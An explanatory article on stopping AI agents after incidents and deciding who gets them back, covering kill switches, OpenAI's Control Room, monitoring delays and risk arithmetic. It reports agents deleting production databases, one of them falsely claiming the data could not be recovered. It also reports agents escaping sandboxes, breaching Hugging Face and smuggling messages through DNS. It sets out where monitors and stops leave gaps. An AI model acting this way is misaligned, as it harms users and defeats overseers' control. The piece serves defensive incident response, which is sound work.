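# Shutting Down an AI Agent After an Incident and Deciding Who Gets It Back

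## What is switched off after an incident, and the choice that follows

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software, tools and credentials that let it act on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent edits files, runs programs, changes databases and sends messages, sometimes for hours without anyone approving each step. When one of these actions does damage, or nearly does, the agent's administrators can switch it off, and they eventually have to decide whether to switch it on again, and for whom. "Administrators" here means anyone with the power to disable or restore an agent, whether at the company that developed the model, the vendor that sells the agent or the organisation that uses it.

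In July 2025, for example, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent also generated a message that the data could not be recovered, but a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, restored them. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin was working with the agent again on 19 July, and it broke another freeze on 20 July.

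He had gone back before anyone had removed the cause. SaaStr's account said the biggest problem was that development work and live business data shared a single database, so the agent could reach live records when it was only supposed to be building and testing. In a post of 20 July, reproduced by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had started to separate the two automatically. This addresses the deletion, but SaaStr doubted that the accompanying changes would enforce a freeze. A residual fault is a cause that remains after the repair, or a closely related one, and checking that the lost data are back can't rule it out.

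### The parts of an agent

Four parts of an agent matter when switching it off. The model is the trained AI system, which only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and carries out its actions. Tools are the functions available to the model, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent is allowed access.

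Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, presents a credential if another system requires one, and sends the result back to the model, which then names the next action. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or something interrupts it. Many agents have more components. TechInformed's article on joint guidance from American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies also lists memory and planning workflows, and some agents start other agents to handle subtasks.

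The parts usually sit on different computers, and different companies often control them. On 24 April 2026, an agent used one command to delete the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental companies, and the backups kept with it. According to the founder, as reported in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had misused a root token, a credential with very wide rights, at the hosting company Railway. So Anthropic could have cut off the model, the people running Cursor could have ended the harness, and PocketOS or Railway could have cancelled the token. But the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to do any of this by hand. A manual stop will often come too late to prevent the first harm, but it can still prevent the next one.

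The effect of a shutdown depends on which part is switched off. If an administrator switches off the model, the harness receives no further instructions, but programs it has already launched may keep running. If the administrator ends the harness instead, the token stays valid, and any other program with a copy can use it. Cancelling the token blocks the agent from one system, but the agent keeps running and may still hold other tokens. Removing a tool is the most selective option, since an administrator can let the agent keep searching support tickets but stop it from changing them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service and revoking a credential does not stop work already underway.

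An access path is any route by which an agent reaches a system, such as a credential, a tool, a network connection or a service that several agents share. A kill switch is a control prepared in advance that stops an agent or closes its access paths at once. Some kill switches are close to a single button, but *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt agents, concludes that an effective stop may need simultaneous action at several sites, each controlled by a different actor.

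### From detection to restoration

Security teams had a routine for incidents long before they had agents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups the work under detect, respond and recover. The 2012 edition divided the later part into containment, eradication and recovery. OpenAI advises companies to plan for four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The labels vary more than the order, which for an agent is detect, stop, contain, repair and restore.

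Detection begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a user finds data missing. It can happen before any damage is done, because OpenAI's definition of an incident includes any failure or misuse that could plausibly produce an unauthorised effect. Stopping the agent ends the activity that the monitor or user noticed.

An incident is contained when the harmful activity has stopped and cannot restart through another access path. Stopping the agent can fall well short of this. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that by the time an administrator stops an agent, it may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or launched a program that runs on its own.

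Repair includes both mending what the agent damaged and removing the reason it could do the damage, and the two are easy to confuse. In Lemkin's case, the rollback mended the damage within a day or so but did not remove the cause. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* collected the messages in which the Replit agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model generated that explanation the same way it generates any other sentence, including its false statement about recovery. Logs of what the harness ran, with which credential and against which database, are a much safer basis for a diagnosis than the agent's own explanation.

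Agents fit the old routine badly at the last step, restoration. In an ordinary intrusion, the defenders remove the attacker and restore the system it damaged, such as a mail server. After an agent incident, the organisation also wants to restore the agent that caused the damage. The standard guidance covers restoring a mail server in much more detail than restoring an agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies nearly the same steps to catastrophic cases, in which people have lost control of an AI system, but the order of steps alone does not determine who should get an agent back.

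*AIR* (2026) describes a framework that builds the whole cycle into the agent's loop, with checks while it runs, containment, recovery, and measures to prevent a recurrence. That could shorten the time an agent spends out of use. But the paper acknowledges that the framework relies on well-designed rules and on the quality of the agent's reasoning. After an incident, that reasoning is one of the things in doubt.

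Nelson and colleagues recall that when the 2012 guidance appeared, teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Few users can go that long without asking for the agent back. Administrators therefore tend to face the decision about who gets it back in the middle of the repair, when they have a theory of the cause but little proof.

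### Who the administrators are and what they lose

A laboratory trains and tests its models on a research cluster, a large pool of computers. The cluster's administrators are the researchers who run the experiments, the security staff on call and the leaders above both. OpenAI described such a setting in its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well a model could find and exploit security flaws, so that OpenAI could design safeguards before release. Halting such tests means losing research time and knowledge about how dangerous the model is. A laboratory can therefore argue for a quick restart on safety grounds, and the argument has some force, but it is not evidence that the test environment will hold. OpenAI later announced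 changes that included assigning more clearly who may pause or terminate activity and who may approve restoration.

A vendor, by contrast, runs the harness for many customers at once, so its engineers and executives can disable the agent for all of them, including the great majority who have had no incident. They may also see trouble sooner than any one customer because, as Nelson and colleagues note, a service provider can compare events across its customers. If the vendor shuts the agent down, customers lose whatever they were building, and the vendor loses revenue and, if the outage lasts, customers. The Register quoted Lemkin as saying he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan after three and a half days on one project, and as putting Replit's annual recurring revenue at over $100 million. Each day without the agent would stop charges of that kind across the whole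 customer base.

At a company that uses an agent, the administrators are usually the security team, the IT department and the chief information officer, though senior management may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service. The administrators' control depends on which parts of the system the company runs. According to OpenAI, a company that operates its own agents controls the credentials, the access rules and the environment in which the harness runs, while the model provider supplies only the model's output. If the provider also runs the harness, the company still decides which employees may use the agent and which data it may reach. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the chief information officer should shut down an agent that is built into the vendor's software.

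That company loses working time and any service that has come to depend on the agent. OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives, and few controls make work harder than a shutdown. Employees who lose the approved agent may start pasting company code into personal accounts the same day. Turning the agent off therefore probably lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and administrators can see less of the risk that remains.

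### Four choices

Suppose 200 people at a firm use the same coding agent. This morning the agent damaged a shared system that every team depends on. The administrators have switched the agent off for everyone and are repairing the system. They think they know the cause, and they have a fix that nobody has tested properly yet. One team has a deadline today and planned its work around the agent. Its manager is asking for the agent back now, for that team only.

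The administrators can do one of four things:

- They can keep the agent off for all 200 people until they have tested the repair.
- They can restore it for one user or one task, in this case the deadline team's, while it stays off for the rest. This is selective re-enablement.
- They can restore it in steps, each of which depends on evidence from the one before. This is staged re-enablement, and a condition that must hold before the next stage begins is a gate.
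- They can restore it for everyone who had it before, which is general restoration.

The manager's request is an example of production pressure, the push from deadlines, revenue, customers or superiors to resume work before anyone has shown that resuming is safe. The request is not improper, since the deadline is real and the manager probably knows the consequences of missing it better than the security team does. But the deadline is not evidence that the repair works, and the administrators have to judge the repair separately, even while someone is on the phone.

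Selective and staged re-enablement can look identical for the first hour, because in both, only one team has the agent. In a staged re-enablement, administrators who want to learn something would pick a team whose work exercises the repaired part, watch it closely, and write down beforehand what result would let them go further. In a selective one, a team gets the agent because it has a deadline, and it may have little patience for monitoring. If the day passes quietly, somebody will be tempted to treat it as a successful first stage, even though nobody had set conditions for moving to the next. OpenAI advises companies to document, for each agent in production, what they require before operation resumes. This is useful mainly because it makes a company write the conditions before anyone is pressing for an exception.

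The firm can also make these choices separately for each part of the agent, so it has more options than the manager's request suggests. Giving the team "the agent back" could mean restoring the model and the harness with all the old credentials, or with a new credential that opens only the team's own code. If today's work does not touch the shared system, the narrower access may be all the team needs. With the old credentials, fewer people would be using the agent than yesterday, but each would have the same access to the system it damaged this morning.

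## How a stop works and what it can leave running

The administrators at the 200-person firm have told everyone that the agent is off. They could mean that they ended the session that did the damage, disabled the agent's account, removed one of its tools, cut its network connection, blocked the model's output, or had the vendor withdraw the model from all its customers. Each of these leaves different things running. Until the administrators know which one they did, they can't tell what would start again if they gave the agent back to the deadline team.

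### Where a stop can act

Ending a session is the narrowest stop. A session is one run of the loop between the model and the harness, along with the conversation built up in it. When an administrator or a monitor ends it, the harness stops sending requests to the model. One person loses some work and hardly anyone else notices, so a session stop is reasonable even on weak evidence. But the fault probably lies outside the session. The other 199 people have sessions with the same model, tools and rights, and the user whose session ended can open a new one and paste in the same request.

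Somebody also has to notice that the session has gone wrong, which is hard when it runs for hours and each step looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company found during limited internal use of a long-running model and that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of an agent's actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

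Disabling the agent's identity, the account under which it acts, affects every session that uses the account. The agent can keep running and the model can keep producing output, but other systems refuse new log-ins. Tokens issued before the shutdown may still work, because many services check only that a token's signature is genuine and that it has not expired, without checking with the issuer. If the firm's tokens last an hour, one issued a minute before the shutdown can still open those services for another 59 minutes, unless each service also keeps a list of cancelled tokens.

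Disabling an agent's account can also cut off people and other programs, depending on how the firm set up its accounts, usually long before the incident. If the agent has its own account, only the agent loses access. If it uses employees' accounts, disabling one locks out that employee too. If it shares an account with the nightly backup, that night's backup won't run.

Removing a tool leaves the agent useful for other tasks, but it works badly when another tool can do the same job. For example, an agent that can run arbitrary commands can delete a file without a special tool. OpenAI therefore used a broader stop after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused inference (running a trained model to produce output) on its frontier models for every run in its research clusters that could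 execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause must have stopped many runs that had nothing to do with the breach.

A network cut stops an agent from reaching anything beyond the cut, whichever tool or credential it tries, but the agent can still edit files and exchange messages with other agents on its own side. Everyone else on that part of the network also loses the connection, possibly including the people who need remote access to investigate. OpenAI has since made such a cut part of its normal research setup. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes perimeters that separate the entire research cluster from the internet, because the company now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that its new security standards brought great cost and delays to research.

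Even this kind of cut can leave a gap. In September 2026 an agent in training got out of an isolated environment through DNS, the service that turns site names into network addresses. Almost every program needs DNS, so isolated environments often leave it partly open, and a lookup can carry a short message inside the name. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that the agent disguised questions to an outside chatbot as DNS queries.

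The broadest way to stop an agent is for the provider to withdraw every copy of the model that it serves. All customers lose the model at once, but their harnesses keep working, and a harness that can use several models may send its next request to another one. The provider also can't recall copies it doesn't host, so anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, can keep running it. A provider can also slow a model down instead of withdrawing it. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

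### Blocking the model's output

An administrator can also keep the model available but block it from answering one agent. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, describes a central system that does this for the company's research workloads, which are jobs such as training experiments, model tests and large batches of data processing.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID. Control Room then records the job as terminated and denies its later requests. Clubic notes that an engineer can also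 give the order.

The ID matters because a job may use several models on several engines, while one engine may serve several jobs, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains. Switching off an engine would interrupt other people's work and could still leave part of the job that caused the alarm running on another engine. With the ID, every engine rejects the terminated job and keeps serving the others.

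CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process, which is the job's own code, may keep running after it loses its authorisation, but it can't obtain any more model output through the controlled engines. For example, if the model's last reply was a command to copy 10,000 files, the copying may well finish, but the model never receives the result, so it can't choose what to do next.

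OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. If the stop depended on that code, a bug there could make it fail. The company uses far fewer kinds of inference engine, and they are more uniform. Someone could still bypass the check, by mistake or on purpose, by starting an engine that doesn't consult Control Room. Clubic reports that OpenAI continuously scans its infrastructure for such engines.

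If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every research request until it returns, which engineers call failing closed. Failing open would let every job continue while nobody had a working switch to stop them. Failing closed is safer here, but it means a fault in one service can halt all the research that depends on it, including safety research.

These are OpenAI's claims about its own system, and Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of Control Room. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system to terminate jobs, or how many of those terminations followed false alarms. Reports differ slightly on what the system covers. Raj describes it as already deployed across OpenAI's research infrastructure, whereas Clubic says it covered all experiments on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, with the rest of research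 to follow within days. Both say it does not cover OpenAI's public products, which have separate shutdown mechanisms.

Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI monitors some of this traffic for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, but it can automatically stop only part of what it monitors. The developer documentation from OpenAI divides requests as follows:

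- If a request goes through the Responses API and uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection or OpenAI's own compaction, the system can recognise that it continues an earlier conversation and block further execution.
- If a request goes through the Responses API without any of these, the system monitors it and can send the customer an alert, but doesn't stop the conversation.
- If a request goes through the Chat Completions API, this monitoring doesn't cover it, although other safety checks still apply.

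The difference probably exists for the same reason that OpenAI uses job IDs, which is that OpenAI has to recognise when the next request comes from the thing it stopped. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next call, a WebSocket keeps a connection open, and compaction condenses a long conversation so it can continue. Each lets OpenAI link one request to the next. Without such a link, a continuing conversation can look like a new one.

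When the system blocks a request before the reply has begun, the customer's harness receives an error code, and the customer's software determines what happens next. The harness should stop and notify somebody, but it might instead retry or pass the whole conversation to another provider's model. A firm that relies on this stop therefore needs to know which interface its harness uses and how it handles the error. Setting up alerts isn't enough because, according to the documentation, it does not enable automatic stopping.

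### Detection, decision and propagation

Stopping an agent takes time at three stages. Detection lasts from the start of the harmful activity until an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it. Decision lasts from the alert until the order to stop. Propagation lasts from the order until it has taken effect everywhere it needs to.

OpenAI has published figures that bear on all three. In August 2026 it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November the company gave 35 seconds as the longest that Control Room takes to halt output after an order. If each step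 took as long as these figures allow, the total would be:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 3,635 seconds

The switch accounts for about 1% of that. OpenAI is working to reduce the switch's 35 seconds to zero, but taking one minute off the decision would save more time. The sum is only an illustration, because the figures come from different months and systems. Both half-hours are also targets, so a real alert may arrive much sooner, or later.

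The 35 seconds come from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, which OpenAI added because there are so many inference requests. An engine can keep treating a job as authorised after Control Room has terminated it, until the stored answer expires.

Harmful activity can also run for longer than an hour, because the one-hour alert target starts only when monitoring flags something. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated monitoring, followed by a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer examines an agent's recent work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. These checks cover frontier reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of the coding agent Codex. OpenAI is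 moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Even then, harmful activity that began just after a check could go unexamined for half an hour, and adding the one-hour target would make the worst case 90 minutes.

Other traffic first goes through probes, lightweight classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of what the probes let through to the reviewer anyway, so a harmful item that the probes miss has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. If the probes miss ten and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, though the reviewer could still fail to recognise it.

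Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the September escape through DNS within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Up to that point, the response was well ahead of these targets. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and Diario TI describes confusion over whether it should stop at all. Somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If those hours ran from the start of the review, the whole response took about 168 minutes, nearly 90% of it after the review had begun.

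OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule the month before. The rule is a good one, mainly because it says a team should pause a run unless it can show within half an hour that nothing is wrong. If the rule applied to the September alert, the team took about five times as long as it allowed. SecurityWeek reported that responders are "required" to pause, but OpenAI wrote "expected", and an expectation may not be enough when people disagree about whether to interrupt an expensive run.

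OpenAI said after the September case that it was fixing these operational gaps. Control Room could plausibly fix the mechanical gap, since a stop order no longer depends on the job's own code, but a faster way to stop a job can't resolve confusion about whether to stop it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't explicitly link Control Room to the episode.

One way to avoid the confusion is to let the monitor decide. Clubic reports that OpenAI allows its monitoring model to stop an experiment without waiting for a human, depending on the severity of the case. This removes the second half-hour, but the stop still takes 35 seconds to take effect. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an agent working at that speed could do the same damage nearly four times in that period. Automatic stops also mean more interruptions from false alarms. In a research run, these mostly waste time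 on expensive computers, but suddenly stopping an agent that is halfway through moving a customer's money could itself do harm. Automatic stops are therefore easiest to justify where work can resume with little loss.

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on the incident. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July breach with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and more than 30 hours before the point where the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Even if the team had used its full half-hour to decide, it would have had over 29 hours to spare. PocketOS had no such margin. Only limits already in place when the agent acts, such as a token that doesn't permit deletion, can help against harm that fast.

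The replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction, and no independent validation of it has been published. It also assumed that misalignment monitors were running, but they were not active on the evaluations where the breach began. Without a running monitor, detection can take any length of time. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For less capable models, down to those just above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads but not all. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored, which creates a standing temptation to leave some workloads unmonitored.

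### What survives a stop

If the firm's administrators have ended the session, disabled the account and blocked the model's output, the agent can do nothing new, but its earlier actions may still be having effects.

Queued tasks are the most immediate problem. Agents often put tasks in a queue, which other computers work through in order. Many queues check permission only when a task enters, so if the administrators stop an agent after 40 of its 500 queued database changes have run, the other 460 may still go ahead. The administrators have to pause the queue as well. That also holds up everybody else's tasks, so they have to work out which ones came from the agent.

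Scheduled work is easier to miss because nothing is running when the administrators look. An agent may have set a clean-up script to run every night. If the script contains the same mistake that caused today's damage, the damage will recur tonight while the agent is off. Administrators can start by searching for schedules that the agent's account created, but that search will miss any line the agent added to someone else's schedule.

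An agent's sub-agents may have their own sessions and credentials, so a stop reaches them only if they can be linked to the agent that started them. Under Control Room's design, a stop cuts off the output of the parent and of any sub-agent that uses the same job ID, but a sub-agent that has a separate ID or calls another company's model keeps running. A harness should therefore record which agent started which and pass a stop order down the whole tree.

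Saved state is harmless during the shutdown but can do a lot of harm afterwards. Many agents keep notes, summaries or a list of remaining steps so that they can continue a long task later. An agent that restarts with those files may resume the plan that the administrators interrupted, and other agents may read the files too. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board inside a package manager, a service for sharing software, and messages in such a place can outlast the agent that wrote them. Deleting everything would remove the danger, but it would also destroy evidence that investigators need and notes that users want. It is better to copy the files somewhere the agent can't reach and restart it without them.

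Credentials are the hardest to be sure about, because a system accepts a copy just as it accepts the original. An agent may have written a token into a script or a log, handed it to a sub-agent, or used its access to create a new key under another name. Disabling the agent's account may leave such a key working. The cautious response is to replace every credential the agent could read, including those nobody issued to it. That can break every program that relied on the old ones, and administrators short of time will be tempted to replace only the credentials that appear in the logs, which is reasonable only if the logs are complete and the agent could not have altered them.

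### When "off" does not hold

All of this assumes that an agent stays off once somebody turns it off, which was not true for some OpenAI customers on 2 October 2025. According to the incident notice in IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a range of features in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, including Codex and ChatGPT's agent, went missing, became unavailable or were "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off". The incident lasted about 21 hours.

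The notice tied the affected features to role-based access control, where a person's role determines what they may use. A customer's administrator sees a page of settings, but the vendor's shared permission system has to enforce them. When that system fails, the page can show "off" while the feature is on. A firm that had disabled Codex after an incident that week could have found it available to staff again, although nobody had decided to restore it.

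Correcting the central record doesn't always end such a fault at once. If other services keep cached copies of people's permissions, they go on using the old copies until those expire or somebody clears them. The same kind of delay accounts for Control Room's 35 seconds, but a service that refreshed its permissions once a day could take a day to catch up. A slow cache also delays a stop, so the firm should know how long its vendor's services keep their copies.

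The outage also removed some features and switched on others against the customer's wishes. If every feature had switched off when it failed, customers would have lost working time, but no agent that an administrator had turned off would have been running. A firm can't redesign its vendor's permission system, but after a stop it can try the agent from an ordinary user's account instead of trusting the settings page. It can also cancel the agent's credentials at its own systems, so that the agent can't get into them even if the vendor's fault brings it back.

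### Coordinating a stop and rehearsing it

A firm often needs several of these stops at once, from companies that each have their own support desk. If the companies can't all act together, the order of the stops matters.

If administrators cancel a credential while the model can still respond, the harness will report the refused access to the model, which may try another way, as it might after any other failed command. Blocking the model's output first prevents that. But a program that the agent has already launched can run without the model, so if a script is deleting records, the administrators should first cancel the credential it is using. They can then block the output, end the harness and look for queued and scheduled work. They should save the logs before shutting down any machine that holds the only copy.

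Nobody will work this out calmly during an incident, so administrators have reason to rehearse it in a stand-down drill, where they order their agents to stop although nothing is wrong. Some existing tests partly overlap with such a drill. OpenAI, for instance, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or escape their security boundaries, and it replayed the July breach to test whether its monitors would notice. These test containment and detection. In September, the stop failed even though detection worked, and a drill that continued until the run had actually ended might have exposed the problem beforehand.

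The 200-person firm could run a simple version in an afternoon. First, the organisers have the agent create a few harmless leftovers: a task in the queue, a scheduled script that writes one line to a file overnight, a sub-agent with a long job, and a copy of a test token that opens an empty database. They then send a realistic alert to whoever is on call, who hasn't been told when to expect it. They record when the alert arrived, when somebody ordered the stop and when the agent last did anything, so the firm has its own times for detection, decision and propagation.

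The drill should cover everyone who uses the agent at least once, even though 200 people will lose some working time. A trial with five volunteers would take up less working time, but it probably won't reveal that the agent shares an account with the nightly backup. The firm should also repeat the drill when it changes its vendor or harness, since the old results may no longer apply. The organisers need to check the next morning whether the file has a new line and the test token still opens the database.

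## One user or everyone: comparing the risks

The compromise offered by the deadline team's manager sounds safe because one team can surely do less damage than 200 people. How much less depends on what kind of fault the repair may have missed. A small calculation with invented figures can illustrate this. The amounts matter less than how they change with the assumptions.

### An illustrative model

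The model has four quantities:

- p is the chance that a residual fault has survived the repair.
- q is the chance that such a fault damages a shared system in any one session-hour, meaning one agent running for one hour.
- C is the cost of that damage.
- T is the number of session-hours the administrators allow.

If the fault is there, the agent gets through one session-hour without damage with probability 1 − q, and through all T of them with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. The chance of damage is whatever remains, so:

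expected loss = p × C × (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)

An expected loss is an average over many firms in the same position, so any single firm loses either C or nothing. The model includes the damage only once because the administrators would presumably switch the agent off again afterward.

Researchers have used similar formulas elsewhere. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) models a self-driving car that either has no dangerous fault or has some unknown chance of an accident on each trip. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance that a language model produces at least one harmful output over many requests, each with its own probability. The firm's model uses the same q for every hour, which is simpler but less realistic.

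Suppose the administrators put p at 0.2 and q at 0.0005, or one session-hour in 2,000, and expect damage to the shared system to cost $2 million. To keep things simple, the deadline team's remaining work comes down to one person, for whom the agent is worth $1,000 an hour today. The other 199 people gain $50 an hour each. Over an eight-hour day the results are:

| | One user | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
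| Session-hours | 8 | 1,600 |
| Chance of damage if the fault is there | 0.4% | 55% |
| Expected loss | about $1,600 | about $220,000 |
| Gain | $8,000 | $87,600 |

Restoring the agent for the deadline user is clearly worthwhile, but restoring it for everyone clearly isn't. The deadline user could have it back even if the repair had achieved nothing. With the fault certainly present, each hour of use would cost the firm $1,000 on average (0.0005 × $2 million), which equals what the hour is worth to this user but is too much to risk for an hour worth $50.

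General restoration breaks even when p is about 8%, but the administrators should require a slightly lower p because they can get the deadline user's $8,000 at very little risk by restoring access for that user alone. Restoring access for the other 199 people adds $79,600, which covers the extra expected loss only if p is below about 7.3%.

A firm that couldn't survive a $2 million loss should limit the chance of that loss rather than decide by averages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to do this when releasing new software features. The company sets a loss budget and the highest chance it will accept of exceeding it, and an algorithm finds the largest group of users that stays within both limits. If the firm accepted at most a 1% chance of losing the $2 million, it could allow about 102 session-hours, enough for 12 people for the day.

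### Harm that grows with use

Selective re-enablement works well with these figures, for the same reason as the canary release, a common practice in software engineering. Engineers run a new version in a small part of a service for a limited time, compare that part with the rest, and decide whether to continue the rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail, so the harm is proportional to the traffic exposed. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This is a customer's estimate on a vendor's blog, and even if it is accurate, other safeguards are needed for the remaining three quarters.

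In the firm's case, cutting session-hours from 1,600 to 8 divides the expected loss by about 138. The reduction would be just as dependable if each session did its own small harm, such as putting errors into the file its user was editing, because the total would then be the harm per session multiplied by the number of sessions.

In a footnote, Google limits its calculation to availability, meaning whether the service responds, and excludes incidents such as data leaks. This exclusion is important for agents because a version that handles only 5% of the traffic can still leak the whole customer database.

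### When one session is enough

If q is 0.2, so that a surviving fault does its damage in one session-hour out of five, and everything else stays the same, the expected loss with one user rises from $1,600 to about $333,000. With all 200 users it is about $400,000, which is the maximum possible loss in expectation (p × C). By keeping 199 of the 200 people off the agent, the administrators reduce the expected loss by only about 17%.

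Restoring the agent for one user gives up $79,600 in gains to avoid about $67,000 of expected loss, so it comes out slightly worse than restoring it for everyone. Both are much worse than keeping the agent off. With q at 0.2, restoring it for one user is never the best of the three choices, whatever the value of p. If p is above about 4.4%, the firm should keep the agent off, and if p is lower, it may as well restore the agent for everyone.

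Selective re-enablement protects the firm when harm grows with use, but not when a single session can cause the harm, which is not unusual. The PocketOS deletion took one command, which would have been just as destructive if only one customer or employee had been allowed to use the agent.

Nobody knows q on the morning after an incident. At p = 0.2, giving the agent back to the deadline user stops being worth the risk once q passes about 0.25%, or one session-hour in 400. That is only five times the rate in the table, and the administrators can't tell from a single incident which of the two rates they face.

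They can lower C, however, by issuing the narrower credential for the team's own code. If the agent can then do at most $20,000 of damage, the expected loss falls to about $3,300 even with q at 0.2, well under the $8,000 gain. Limiting what a session can reach reduces both kinds of harm, so it should usually come before deciding how many people get the agent.

### What a quiet pilot shows

Suppose the deadline user finishes the day and nothing has gone wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value of p after T clean session-hours:

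new p = p × (1 − q)ᵀ ÷ (p × (1 − q)ᵀ + 1 − p)

With q at 0.0005, eight clean hours lower p only from 20% to 19.94%. An agent that still had the fault would get through such a day 99.6% of the time, so a clean day is very weak evidence that the fault is gone. Lowering p to the break-even point of about 8% takes about 2,125 clean session-hours, which is 266 working days for one user or about 13 for twenty users.

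If q is 0.2, the same quiet day lowers p from 20% to about 4%, but the firm would have taken a 17% chance of losing $2 million to get that evidence. When the fault strikes often, a pilot on live systems provides evidence quickly but is also most dangerous.

Long pilots also carry risk. The 2,125 session-hours have a total expected loss of about $262,000, which is more than the expected loss from restoring the agent for everyone for one day. Spreading the hours over more days makes harm easier to catch early, but it doesn't reduce the risk of each hour on the live system. Administrators therefore have good reason to look first for evidence they can gather without putting anything live at risk, such as by replaying the incident against a copy of the system.

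All of these results depend on a guess about p. Medical researchers use a rule that doesn't require one, called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for r, the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. To show that the agent damages the shared system in no more than one session-hour in 2,000, the firm would need 6,000 session-hours without damage. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the requirement rises to about 9,200.

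Eight hours is too few for the approximation, which works best above 30 trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 31%. One quiet day is thus compatible with a fault in nearly one session-hour out of three, though the true rate may be lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is.

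Both calculations assume that someone would have noticed any damage. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. At the firm, an agent could corrupt records that no one opens until the end of the quarter. A pilot with no reported damage is much stronger evidence of safety if someone has compared the shared system with a known good copy at the end of each day.

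### Asking for less certainty

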